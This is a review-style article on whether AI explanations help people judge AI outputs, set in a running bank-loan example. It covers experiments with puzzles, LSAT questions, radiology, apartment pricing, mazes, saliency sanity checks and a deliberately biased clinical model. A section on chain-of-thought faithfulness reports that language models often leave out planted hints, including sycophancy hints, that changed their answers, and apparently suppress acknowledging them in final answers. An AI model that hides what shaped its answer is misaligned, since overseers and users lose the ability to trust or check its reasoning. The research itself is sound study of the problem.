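Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox* (later revised as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*), found that explanations helped a great deal with one task but made no difference with another. They ran three experiments with university students, who were paid for each correct answer.

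In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, and students had to work out the pattern and pick the missing panel from eight options. They answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a few lines of text from a language model.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
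|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The explanations raised only confidence and didn't help students notice the AI's mistakes. When a student had first disagreed with an AI that was wrong, accuracy was 34 percent both before and after the explanation. But the experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

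In the other two experiments, each student got only one kind of help. The second experiment used ten visual puzzles and 100 students, and the third used ten LSAT questions and 80 students, with 20 students in each group. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six of the ten, so a student who always copied it would have scored 60 percent.

| Help given | Visual puzzles | LSAT questions |
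|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | not tested |
| AI's answer | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and heatmap | 55.0% | not tested |
| Answer and language-model explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | not tested | 55.5% |
| Answer and predicted probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |

Predicted probabilities are the model's estimates of how likely each option is to be correct. Students who saw them had the highest accuracy of any group on the visual puzzles, though the advantage over seeing the AI's answer alone was not significant. The probabilities also seemed to help students recover from errors, which they did in 37.5 percent of cases, compared with 16.2 percent with the language model's explanations. In a group of 20 students facing four wrong answers each, that is 30 of 80 cases compared with 13.

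Cohen and colleagues also calculated how well selective automation, which leaves the easier cases to the AI, would have worked. Their rule used the AI's answer when its most probable option was more than 10 percentage points ahead of the second, and the student's answer otherwise. This would have scored 69.5 percent, well above both the students and the AI. But the calculation reused the answers of the 20 students who had seen the probabilities, so nobody has tested the rule on new people.

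The groups also differed in more than their explanations. The language-model group saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The heatmap and probability groups saw answers from DCNet, a network built for such puzzles, and the group that saw answers without explanations got five from each. The researchers chose the ten puzzles separately for each condition so that the AI got six of them right, which means the groups may have faced different puzzles. If Claude's mistakes were on harder puzzles than DCNet's, students would have corrected fewer of them regardless of the explanation.

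The researchers later toned down their conclusions. The first version claimed that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's errors on visual puzzles. The significance tests in that version counted selective automation as a sixth group, although it had no participants of its own. In the revised version, the difference in error recovery has a p-value of .055, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. A difference at least that large would turn up about one time in 18 even if the kind of help made no difference. The revision also has a milder title and concludes that no single kind of support was consistently best. On the visual puzzles, explanations brought no measurable benefit, but the evidence that they did harm is weak.

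The effect was much larger in the LSAT study, where language-model explanations raised accuracy by 24 points over the AI's answer alone. Sixteen of those points came from students accepting more of the AI's right answers (89.2 percent instead of 62.5 percent), and the other eight came from correcting more of its wrong ones (47.5 percent instead of 27.5 percent). If the explanations had only made students more likely to agree with the AI, students would have corrected fewer wrong answers, so the explanations must have helped them judge the answers. These results call for some caution because the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for correcting wrong answers, and one of the two may be a copying mistake.

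Seeing probabilities did not help the LSAT group. ChatGPT-5 supplied these answers, and its probabilities were numbers it wrote when the researchers asked how confident it was. It often gave wrong answers very high probabilities, and a high confidence score cannot warn people that an answer is wrong.

The LSAT result also conflicts with the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which had about 100 people in each group and found no benefit from explanations on LSAT questions. The explanations may account for part of the difference. Bansal and colleagues took theirs from an exam-preparation book, and they covered only one or two of the options. Cohen and colleagues gave some of their students explanations from the same source, and that group gained only seven points. For the other explanations, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on how each of the four options related to the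 argument, so students could compare the case for the AI's choice with what it had written about the others. The comparison group in the earlier experiment also saw the AI's confidence, which left less for explanations to add. With 20 students in each group, some of the 24-point gain may also be luck.

### Factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on professionals doing tasks close to their normal work. In one experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest x-rays. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100, where a low score meant a probable defect or lesion. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the suspicious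 area.

Only 14 percent of the pictures showed a defect or a lesion, so a worker who approved everything would have been right 86 percent of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items people caught and the share of good items they passed. Approving everything scores 50 percent on this measure.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
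|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

These effects are large compared with Haag's average. Factory workers took about five seconds per picture and radiologists about ten, with or without the heatmaps.

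In the factory, heatmaps helped mostly by leading workers to trust the AI more. Bansal and colleagues warned about this effect, in which people gain simply by agreeing with a better AI. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6 percent and found 92.9 percent of the defects, making five mistakes in 200 pictures. Workers who saw just the score made about 13 mistakes each, nearly all by overruling the AI when it was right. Workers with heatmaps made about three.

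But the heatmaps also made workers better at catching the AI's errors, whereas blind trust would have made them worse. Workers with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI alone, making about three mistakes to its five. Senoner and colleagues had no group working without AI, so nobody knows how well these workers would have done unaided.

The radiologists' improvement is easier to explain by their agreeing with the AI more often. The AI again made five mistakes, this time on 50 x-rays. Radiologists who saw only its score made between 14 and 15, and those who also saw heatmaps made between 10 and 11. Nearly all the radiologists' mistakes were false alarms, because they would rather order an unnecessary scan than miss a lesion, and they found many more lesions than the AI, which caught only 71.4 percent. The heatmaps led them to accept more of the AI's all-clears, which reduced false alarms.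 Radiologists with heatmaps also overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, though that difference may be due to chance. Senoner and colleagues credit the gains in both experiments partly to experts overruling wrong predictions more often, but their figures support this only for the factory experiment.

Reducing false alarms without missing more lesions is an improvement for a hospital, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps helped radiologists tell the AI's correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

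### Explanations that people can check

Senoner and colleagues think earlier studies found little benefit from explanations because those studies used laypeople or oversimplified tasks. But when they repeated the factory task with online workers who had no experience of it, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for the professionals. This is evidence against blaming the use of laypeople, and the task seems to matter more than the person's expertise.

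Cohen and colleagues suggest that an explanation works better when it takes the same form as the problem, so text suits a verbal argument but not a visual pattern. Haag makes a similar argument from cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when information is presented in a way that suits the task. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither is enough to explain the results. The visual puzzles were also tested with a visual explanation, a heatmap, which raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. Bansal and colleagues explained verbal questions in words and found no benefit. Haag's meta-analysis didn't measure how well each explanation suited its task, so it can't settle the question.

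An explanation may also help when people can check it faster than they can solve the problem themselves. For example, a factory worker who sees a red patch on a heatmap of a circuit board can compare that spot with the picture of a faultless board that Siemens provides, and see whether a component is missing without searching the whole board. The worker can also see when the AI has raised a false alarm.

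On a visual puzzle, a heatmap shows which parts of the panels affected the AI's answer but not the rule that the missing panel has to follow, so a student who wants to check the answer still has to solve the puzzle. An LSAT explanation is about a short argument that the student has on the screen, and checking a claim about what the argument assumes is easier than thinking of it. Lung x-rays fall somewhere between the two. The heatmap shows the radiologist where to look, but deciding whether a faint shadow is a lesion is as hard as before, which would explain why radiologists caught no more of the AI's mistakes.

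This account fits the results, but it was proposed after they were known, and the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. A direct test would keep the task and the AI the same and vary only how easily people could check the explanation.

If it is right, the bank should not expect its feature attributions to help much. A loan officer can confirm in seconds that the applicant missed a payment. But when the attribution shows that the missed payment added 18 percentage points to her risk of default, the officer cannot tell from the file whether 18 is too high.

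## When does a more detailed explanation make people perform worse?

More detail can hurt when it distracts people from the case they are judging, or when it makes an explanation so hard to check that they just accept the AI's answer. In experiments on apartment prices, people who saw a model's exact formula corrected its worst mistake less than people who saw only its answer. In experiments with mazes, people accepted more wrong answers when the AI's route was written out in words than when it was drawn on the maze. These results come from particular tasks. Averaged over many studies, explanations make little difference either way.

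### The apartment-price experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with a total of 3,800 online workers. Each worker used a model to help estimate the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances to the subway and to a school.

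The model was a weighted sum, like the bank's scorecard. For some participants it used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used all eight facts. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while for others the model was a black box. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between the groups' estimates had to come from how the model was presented.

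The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Participants with a model practiced on ten apartments and then priced 12 more. For each of the 12, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added 3 × $350,000 = $1.05 million for the bathrooms, just as it would for a large family apartment, so its price was far too high. An invented apartment has no true sale price, so the researchers measured how far each person's estimate was from the model's, with a larger distance meaning a better correction.

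The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they couldn't pick out chance differences afterwards.

| Finding | Experiments | Preregistered? |
|---|---|---|
| People predict the model's output best when they see two weights | 1 and 2 | Yes |
| On ordinary apartments, people follow the visible two-weight model no more closely than the hidden eight-weight one | 1, 2 and 3 | Yes, but the researchers expected the opposite |
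| People who see the weights correct the three-bathroom price less | 1, 2 and 4 | Yes, though only experiment 2 predicted the direction |
| People who see eight weights are worst at predicting the model's output and at pricing ordinary apartments | 1 and 2 | No |

The last finding is weaker than the others. The researchers had registered a plan to examine how accurate people's estimates were, but they singled out the eight-weight group only after seeing the results. The same pattern appeared in both experiments, so it is probably not due to chance.

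People with a model priced ordinary apartments more accurately than people without one, although they would have done better still by copying its prediction. But they were less accurate than people without a model on the other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

The evidence that showing people the weights did harm is mixed for this second apartment. In the planned tests, people who saw the weights did not follow the model's price significantly more closely, but in an unplanned analysis, their estimates were further from the true sale price. The researchers suspect that two bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment may not be odd enough to produce a clear effect.

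New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, but dividing the prices and maintenance fees by ten in the second experiment hardly changed the results.

### Is information overload the cause?

Information overload happens when people receive so much detail that they miss important facts. Everyone in these experiments was shown that the apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people who were also shown a formula were less likely to notice.

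Another possibility, considered before the first experiment, was that people follow a model more if they understand how it reaches its predictions. The results don't fit this well. If seeing two weights had made people trust the model, they would have followed it more closely on ordinary apartments too, but they didn't.

Anchoring, the tendency of a number people have already seen to pull their later estimates towards it, is harder to rule out. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who knew the weights could work out that the model would predict a very high price, so the guess on their screen was very high. Those without the weights guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the strange layout, and this mistake may have helped them price the apartment.

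In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all 12 apartments before they heard about a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes about as well as people who didn't. Overload can explain this, because participants had looked at the layout before any weights appeared. Anchoring can also explain it, because participants could now anchor on their own first estimate.

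The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, distinguished better between the two explanations. Participants didn't have to guess the model's prediction, so such a guess couldn't anchor them. Half of them saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and asking them to take this into account. People who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's excessive price when there was no message, but the difference between the groups was no longer significant when there was one.

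Anchoring on an earlier guess therefore can't be the whole explanation, and directing people's attention to the layout clearly matters. But "overload" may be too strong a word, because the fourth experiment used only the version with two weights, which is not much to take in. The weights may have distracted people by giving them a sum to do. The researchers recorded estimates and confidence, which don't show what people were looking at. The red message also told people what to do, not just what to notice. On an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, people who saw the weights stayed slightly closer to the model's price despite the message, though this could be chance.

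At the bank, a loan officer might carefully check that the scorecard's points match the income on the form and add up correctly, but overlook that someone typed the income as 300,000 instead of 30,000.

Visible weights still help developers find faults in a model, even though they seem to distract people who are pricing a single apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been much harder with a black box. The experiments covered only one type of model and one subject, and all the participants were laypeople, so estate agents might have reacted differently.

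### When checking costs too much

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who accept an AI's wrong answers are often making a reasonable choice about effort. People can accept the answer, solve the problem themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. They weigh the effort of each option, perhaps unconsciously, against the benefit of being right, and use the explanation only if doing so is worth more to them than either alternative.

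An invented example with the bank's loan officer shows how a longer explanation can fail this test. Suppose a correct decision is worth 20 minutes of her time, and the AI is right in 80 percent of cases. If she works through the file alone or checks an explanation, she is right in 95 percent. The value of each option, in minutes, is:

net value = 20 × share of decisions that are right − minutes spent

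| What the officer does | Minutes spent | Decisions right | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answer | 0 | 80% | 16 |
| Works through the file alone | 5 | 95% | 14 |
| Checks a short explanation | 1 | 95% | 18 |
| Checks a long explanation | 4 | 95% | 15 |

Her best option with the short explanation is to check it. If the bank replaces it with the long one, she is better off accepting the AI's answer, and her accuracy falls from 95 to 80 percent.

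The long explanation isn't worth checking, even though checking it takes less time than working through the file. Checking takes her four minutes per case and makes her right in 15 more cases out of 100, which is worth only 0.15 × 20 = 3 minutes per case. Adding detail might not help, because even if the long explanation let her catch every one of the AI's mistakes, its net value would be 20 − 4 = 16 minutes, no better than accepting the answer unread.

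Checking the long explanation can become worthwhile when the stakes are higher. If a correct decision is worth 40 minutes, checking has a net value of 34 minutes, compared with 33 for working alone and 32 for accepting the AI's answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why many earlier studies found no benefit from explanations. On a reading-comprehension question, for example, following the AI's written reasoning can take about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question.

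### Tests with mazes

Five studies tested the idea with 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. In some conditions it also showed its route. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In the first study, highlighting the route had no detectable effect on overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the 25 by 25 mazes, so not all of their predictions held. But the overall pattern fits their account, because a highlighted route saves little effort on a maze that people can solve at a glance.

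The second study compared the highlighted route with a written one, such as "left, up, right". Both gave the same information, but people had to trace the written route on the maze step by step. As the researchers predicted in their preregistration, people accepted more wrong answers with the written route than with the highlighted one, on both medium and large mazes. An exploratory comparison found no difference between the written route and the AI's answer alone, so a route that was hard to check apparently didn't help people, though it did no measurable harm.

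At the other extreme, one version made the AI's mistakes almost impossible to miss by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. On average, people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers. Only 15 people saw it, though, and the study had no preregistered hypotheses.

Higher pay also reduced overreliance. When 114 people earned 50 cents for each large maze they got right, they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than when they earned one cent. The cost-benefit account predicts this result, which would be unexpected if overreliance were simply a fixed habit.

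A maze is an unusually favourable case because people can check the AI's answer by following the route. The apartment formula is more like the bank's feature attributions. People can check the sum, but they can't tell from that whether a third bathroom is worth $350,000 in a one-bedroom apartment.

### Six ways to show a language model's reasoning

Language models can present their reasoning in many formats, some far more structured than others. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes compared six formats. The problems covered arithmetic, factual questions and logic, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning.

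The researchers planted an error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the texts. Participants had to identify the step with the error or say there was none. A false alarm means someone reported an error in correct reasoning.

| Format | Errors located | False alarms | Preferred by, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3 |
| Plain chain of thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 11 |
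| One of several chains, with the share that agreed | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0 |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 13 |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 11 |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 7 |

The plain chain of thought did best on both measures. The format with a plan was the most popular, but people found only 57 percent of the errors in it and raised more than twice as many false alarms. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them.

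However, only two more people preferred the plan than preferred the plain chain. There is stronger evidence that people misjudge the format that uses smaller problems. More participants picked it than any other format as the best for locating errors and for evaluating reasoning critically. They were nearly right about locating errors, but this format also produced the most false alarms.

The false-alarm rates are uncertain because they are based on few answers. Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, and some of the texts contained an error. Rates of 7.7 and 20.8 percent would fit 2 false alarms in 26 answers and 5 in 24, and a difference of three answers could easily be due to chance.

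The comparison of how well people located errors is also uneven. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in two formats, the one with smaller problems and the one with a template, so people faced a different mix of tasks in those formats. The researchers also acknowledge that a direct answer has hardly any steps in which to locate an error.

People located far more errors with a plain chain of thought than with a direct answer, so these results don't suggest that less reasoning is always better. Adding structure to the reasoning didn't help. With the template format, 64 percent of responses identified a point where the reasoning changed direction, the highest share for any format. But participants agreed least about which of its steps led most directly to the answer, and they rated it the hardest to understand. The template gives readers an abstract scheme to follow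 as well as the solution, which may be more than they need to find a wrong number.

### A theory of too much transparency

*The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (Margondai and Mouloua, 2026) proposes a mathematical theory in which performance follows an upside-down U, improving with moderate detail and worsening with a great deal of it. It suggests that explanations lead people to question their own judgement, which uses up working memory and weakens their sense of control. In this theory, people stop using the AI's help once their sense of control drops below a threshold.

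The theory assigns each explanation an information level I, from 0 to 5, and gives the rate at which a person's sense of control grows or shrinks:

growth rate = 0.10 − 0.05 × I − 0.01 × I²

At detail level 1, the sense of control grows slowly, at a rate of 0.04. Above a level of about 1.5 it shrinks, and at level 4 the rate is −0.26. The theory predicts that an average person given that much detail gives up on the AI after about 25 minutes.

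Margondai and Mouloua tested these predictions only on simulated users, whose behaviour they generated from the same equations. The close match they report is a check on the mathematics and provides no evidence about people. They also assumed the upside-down U by writing the quality of decisions as 10 × I × e^(−0.04 × I²), which rises and then falls whatever real users do. As printed, the formula peaks when I is about 3.5, although the paper reports a peak at 2.

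The paper relies heavily on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) for evidence that the curve exists in people. It cites the study for an upside-down U and for participants' reports of feeling overwhelmed, but the study contains neither result. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The researchers varied when and how the AI's suggestion appeared, but did not vary the amount of explanation in steps. Participants found the task easier when the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately than when they had no AI, rating its difficulty at 2.9 and 3.7 respectively on a scale from 1 to 5.

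Margondai and Mouloua also cite this study as evidence that delayed advice can be more accurate than immediate advice. The study included designs that delayed the AI's suggestion, but Buçinca and colleagues analysed them together with one that let people ask for it. As a group, these designs improved decisions only when the AI was wrong and did not improve overall performance.

The paper's other main evidence comes from figures it attributes to a 2021 study of physicians by Wanner and colleagues. According to these figures, performance was 55 percent with explanations of a whole model and 81 to 87 percent with explanations of single outputs. Even if these figures are right, they compare two kinds of explanation rather than different amounts of detail.

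The apartment experiments give the theory mixed support. On ordinary apartments, people who saw eight weights strayed further from the model's predictions than the other groups did, which might mean they had partly given up on the model. But on the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's prediction than those who didn't, although under the theory they should have moved away from it. Margondai and Mouloua say they are now running an experiment with people in which they vary the complexity of explanations and track both working memory and the sense of control.

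## How can an explanation mislead users about the system?

An explanation can mislead people because it is unfaithful to how the system works, because they misread it, or because seeing any explanation makes them more confident. The best evidence is about unfaithful explanations. Some heatmaps look almost the same after researchers have erased everything the model learned, and language models' explanations often omit something that changed the answer. But even a faithful explanation may not protect people. In a trial with 457 clinicians, heatmaps that revealed a model's bias did not measurably reduce the harm the model did.

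### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the model

Researchers had often favoured heatmap methods because the pictures looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing these methods by erasing what a network has learned. If a heatmap describes what the network learned, it should change.

Researchers took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output, until every weight was random. At each step they made a new heatmap of the same picture and compared it with the original heatmap.

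The plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel, passed the test because its heatmaps changed a great deal. GradCAM, which applies the same idea to a late layer of the network, also passed. But the heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, however many layers were random. They also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model. A heatmap can therefore trace the outline of a bird without showing anything about how the network recognised it.

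Integrated gradients, the method that did best in Basaran and Dressler's faithfulness test on a mobile network, had a subtler problem. After several layers had been randomised, the bird was still visible in the heatmap. Yet the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, had stopped matching the original almost as soon as the first layers changed. The outline survives because the method multiplies the network's response to each pixel by the pixel's own value. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels have the value zero:

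score of a background pixel = 0 × the network's response = 0

Any network gives the background a score of zero, so the heatmap shows the shape of the digit even if the network has learned nothing. An engineer who compares the numbers can notice the difference, but a person looking at the picture probably won't.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so the networks could only memorise them and did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the answer. The researchers think an analyst could mistake the integrated-gradients heatmaps from such a network for genuine explanations.

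Some of these results depend on the test pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. This time Guided Backpropagation passed, as did the plain gradient. A likely reason is that when a photograph contains only a bird, the explanations for a trained network and a random one may both highlight the bird because there is little else to highlight.

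The later paper accepts the principle that an explanation of a model has to depend on the model. It also points out that nobody knows what the correct heatmap looks like, so passing the check rules out one kind of failure but doesn't prove that a method is faithful. A bank that wants heatmaps of house photographs would have to run the check on its own network and photographs.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

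For language models, researchers can test faithfulness by planting a hint. Suppose the bank's language model approves a loan application. The bank then submits the same file with an added note that the branch manager expects a refusal, and the model refuses. The note probably caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Over many such cases, the measure is:

faithfulness rate = chains of thought that acknowledge the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

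*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which used six kinds of hint, found faithfulness rates of only 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a long and detailed chain may still leave something out.

Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, giving 41,832 answers in total. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases.

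The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. "Consistency" hints had the lowest rate, at 35.5 percent, followed by "sycophancy" hints, which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, at 53.9 percent. Young had expected models to leave out hints in metadata, or hints about how the answers would be graded, most often. The sycophancy result is a concern for ordinary use, because people often tell a chatbot what they think before asking for its opinion.

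A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' thinking text but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The final answers might also omit the hint because they are summaries. Either way, a loan officer who reads only the final answer would usually not learn about the branch manager's note.

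These rates are less precise than they look, because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's main method was a search for set phrases followed by a panel of three language models. When he applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A five-point gap between two models could therefore come from the classification method, but the gap between 40 and 90 percent is much too large for that. Comparing Young's models with the Claude figure from 2025 is also risky, because the two studies may have counted acknowledgments differently.

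How often a model reports a hint can depend more on the kind of hint than on the model. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, reported 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A researcher could therefore make the same model look almost completely faithful or unfaithful by choosing which hints to use.

Even a high rate would show only that the model mentions the kinds of influence the researchers planted. The bank's model might always mention the manager's note but never the applicant's postcode. But a chain of thought doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Young also cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it can help people detect dangerous behaviour even if it isn't strictly faithful.

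### A biased model with revealing heatmaps

People can also misunderstand an accurate explanation. SmoothGrad averages gradient heatmaps over slightly altered copies of a picture. Its heatmaps changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels, as those of a faithful method should. But they added little to the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons who assessed 25 brain scans. The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5 percent without AI, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 percent when they also saw the heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of medical research, rates the neurosurgeon study as having a low risk of bias.

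*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised trial, is the most direct test of whether heatmaps can help users notice a faulty model. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest x-ray. They then judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

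The clinicians judged two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0 percent. They then saw six cases with AI predictions. In three of these the predictions came from a standard model, and in the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the x-rays. These are the changes from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

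| | AI prediction alone | AI prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Malcom and Smith's article from the university's medical centre, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describes one of the biases. The model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, and the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Sarah Jabbour said that the team had meant the heatmaps to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving wrongly and ignore it.

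With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps might therefore have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, or reduced accuracy slightly further. They were clearly not an adequate safeguard, because clinicians who saw them were still less accurate than they had been without any AI. Most of the loss from the biased model came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patient didn't have.

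Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to work out what the heatmap means. A red patch over a bone marks an area the model found useful. To recognise the bias, a clinician has to realise that bone density reveals age and that the model is using age as a shortcut. Otherwise, they may assume that the model has detected a real symptom. Similarly, if a feature attribution gives most of the weight to an applicant's postcode, a loan officer could wrongly assume that the postcode reflects something relevant, such as house prices.

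The trial used an online survey, so clinicians couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague to look at the x-ray. The participants were also younger than average, and specialists who work more closely with images might have understood the heatmaps better.

### Wrong reasons for a right answer

A false explanation may also affect what people learn, even if the answer it comes with is correct. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 online participants, who classified pictures of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each participant classified six pictures alone, then 12 with the help assigned to their group, then six more alone. At the end, they described each style in their own words.

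GPT-4o supplied the help, and the researchers made sure that its classification was always right. The wrong explanations were not easy to spot, because they referred to features that were visible in the picture but attributed them to the wrong style. There were 40 people in each group:

| | No AI | AI answer alone | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with help | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
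| Accuracy afterwards, alone | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Score for describing the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

Wrong explanations most clearly damaged people's understanding of the styles. People who had read them described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the AI's answer. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. The group with wrong explanations also scored below the group with no AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

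The study's main prediction, that wrong explanations would make people worse at classifying buildings by themselves, was not supported. People who had read wrong explanations were afterwards 9.2 points less accurate than people who had read correct ones, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They were only two points less accurate than people who had seen the AI's answer alone.

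The paper's abstract nevertheless reports "impaired procedural knowledge", meaning a reduced ability to do the task. Spitzer and colleagues base this partly on how far accuracy fell once the AI's help was gone. But accuracy fell about as much after wrong explanations (22.7 points) as after no explanations (22.5 points), so the drop seems to come from losing the AI's help rather than from the wrong explanations.

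While the AI was available, people with wrong explanations were significantly less accurate than people with correct ones, but not significantly less accurate than those who saw only the answer. Since the AI was always right, every mistake in these three groups meant someone had rejected a correct answer. A wrong explanation can therefore make people distrust good advice, a harm that experiments on overreliance don't measure.

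At the bank, the main danger would be to trainees. If the AI correctly refuses risky applicants but gives false reasons, a new loan officer may make good decisions with the system while learning the wrong rules for judging applications. She would then be poorly prepared to explain a refusal to an applicant or to notice when the system makes a mistake. The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, so nobody knows whether months of such explanations would do more harm.

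### More confidence in right and wrong answers

In the experiment with buildings, average trust in the AI was 48.8 percent with correct explanations, 47.1 percent with wrong ones and 44.7 percent with none. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations increase trust whether or not they are correct. But the differences are small, and people who had no AI help reported more trust than those who saw only its answers.

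*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Theta answered half of them correctly, but participants didn't know this and never learned whether their own answers were right. ChatGPT wrote Theta's explanations, including convincing ones for the wrong answers.

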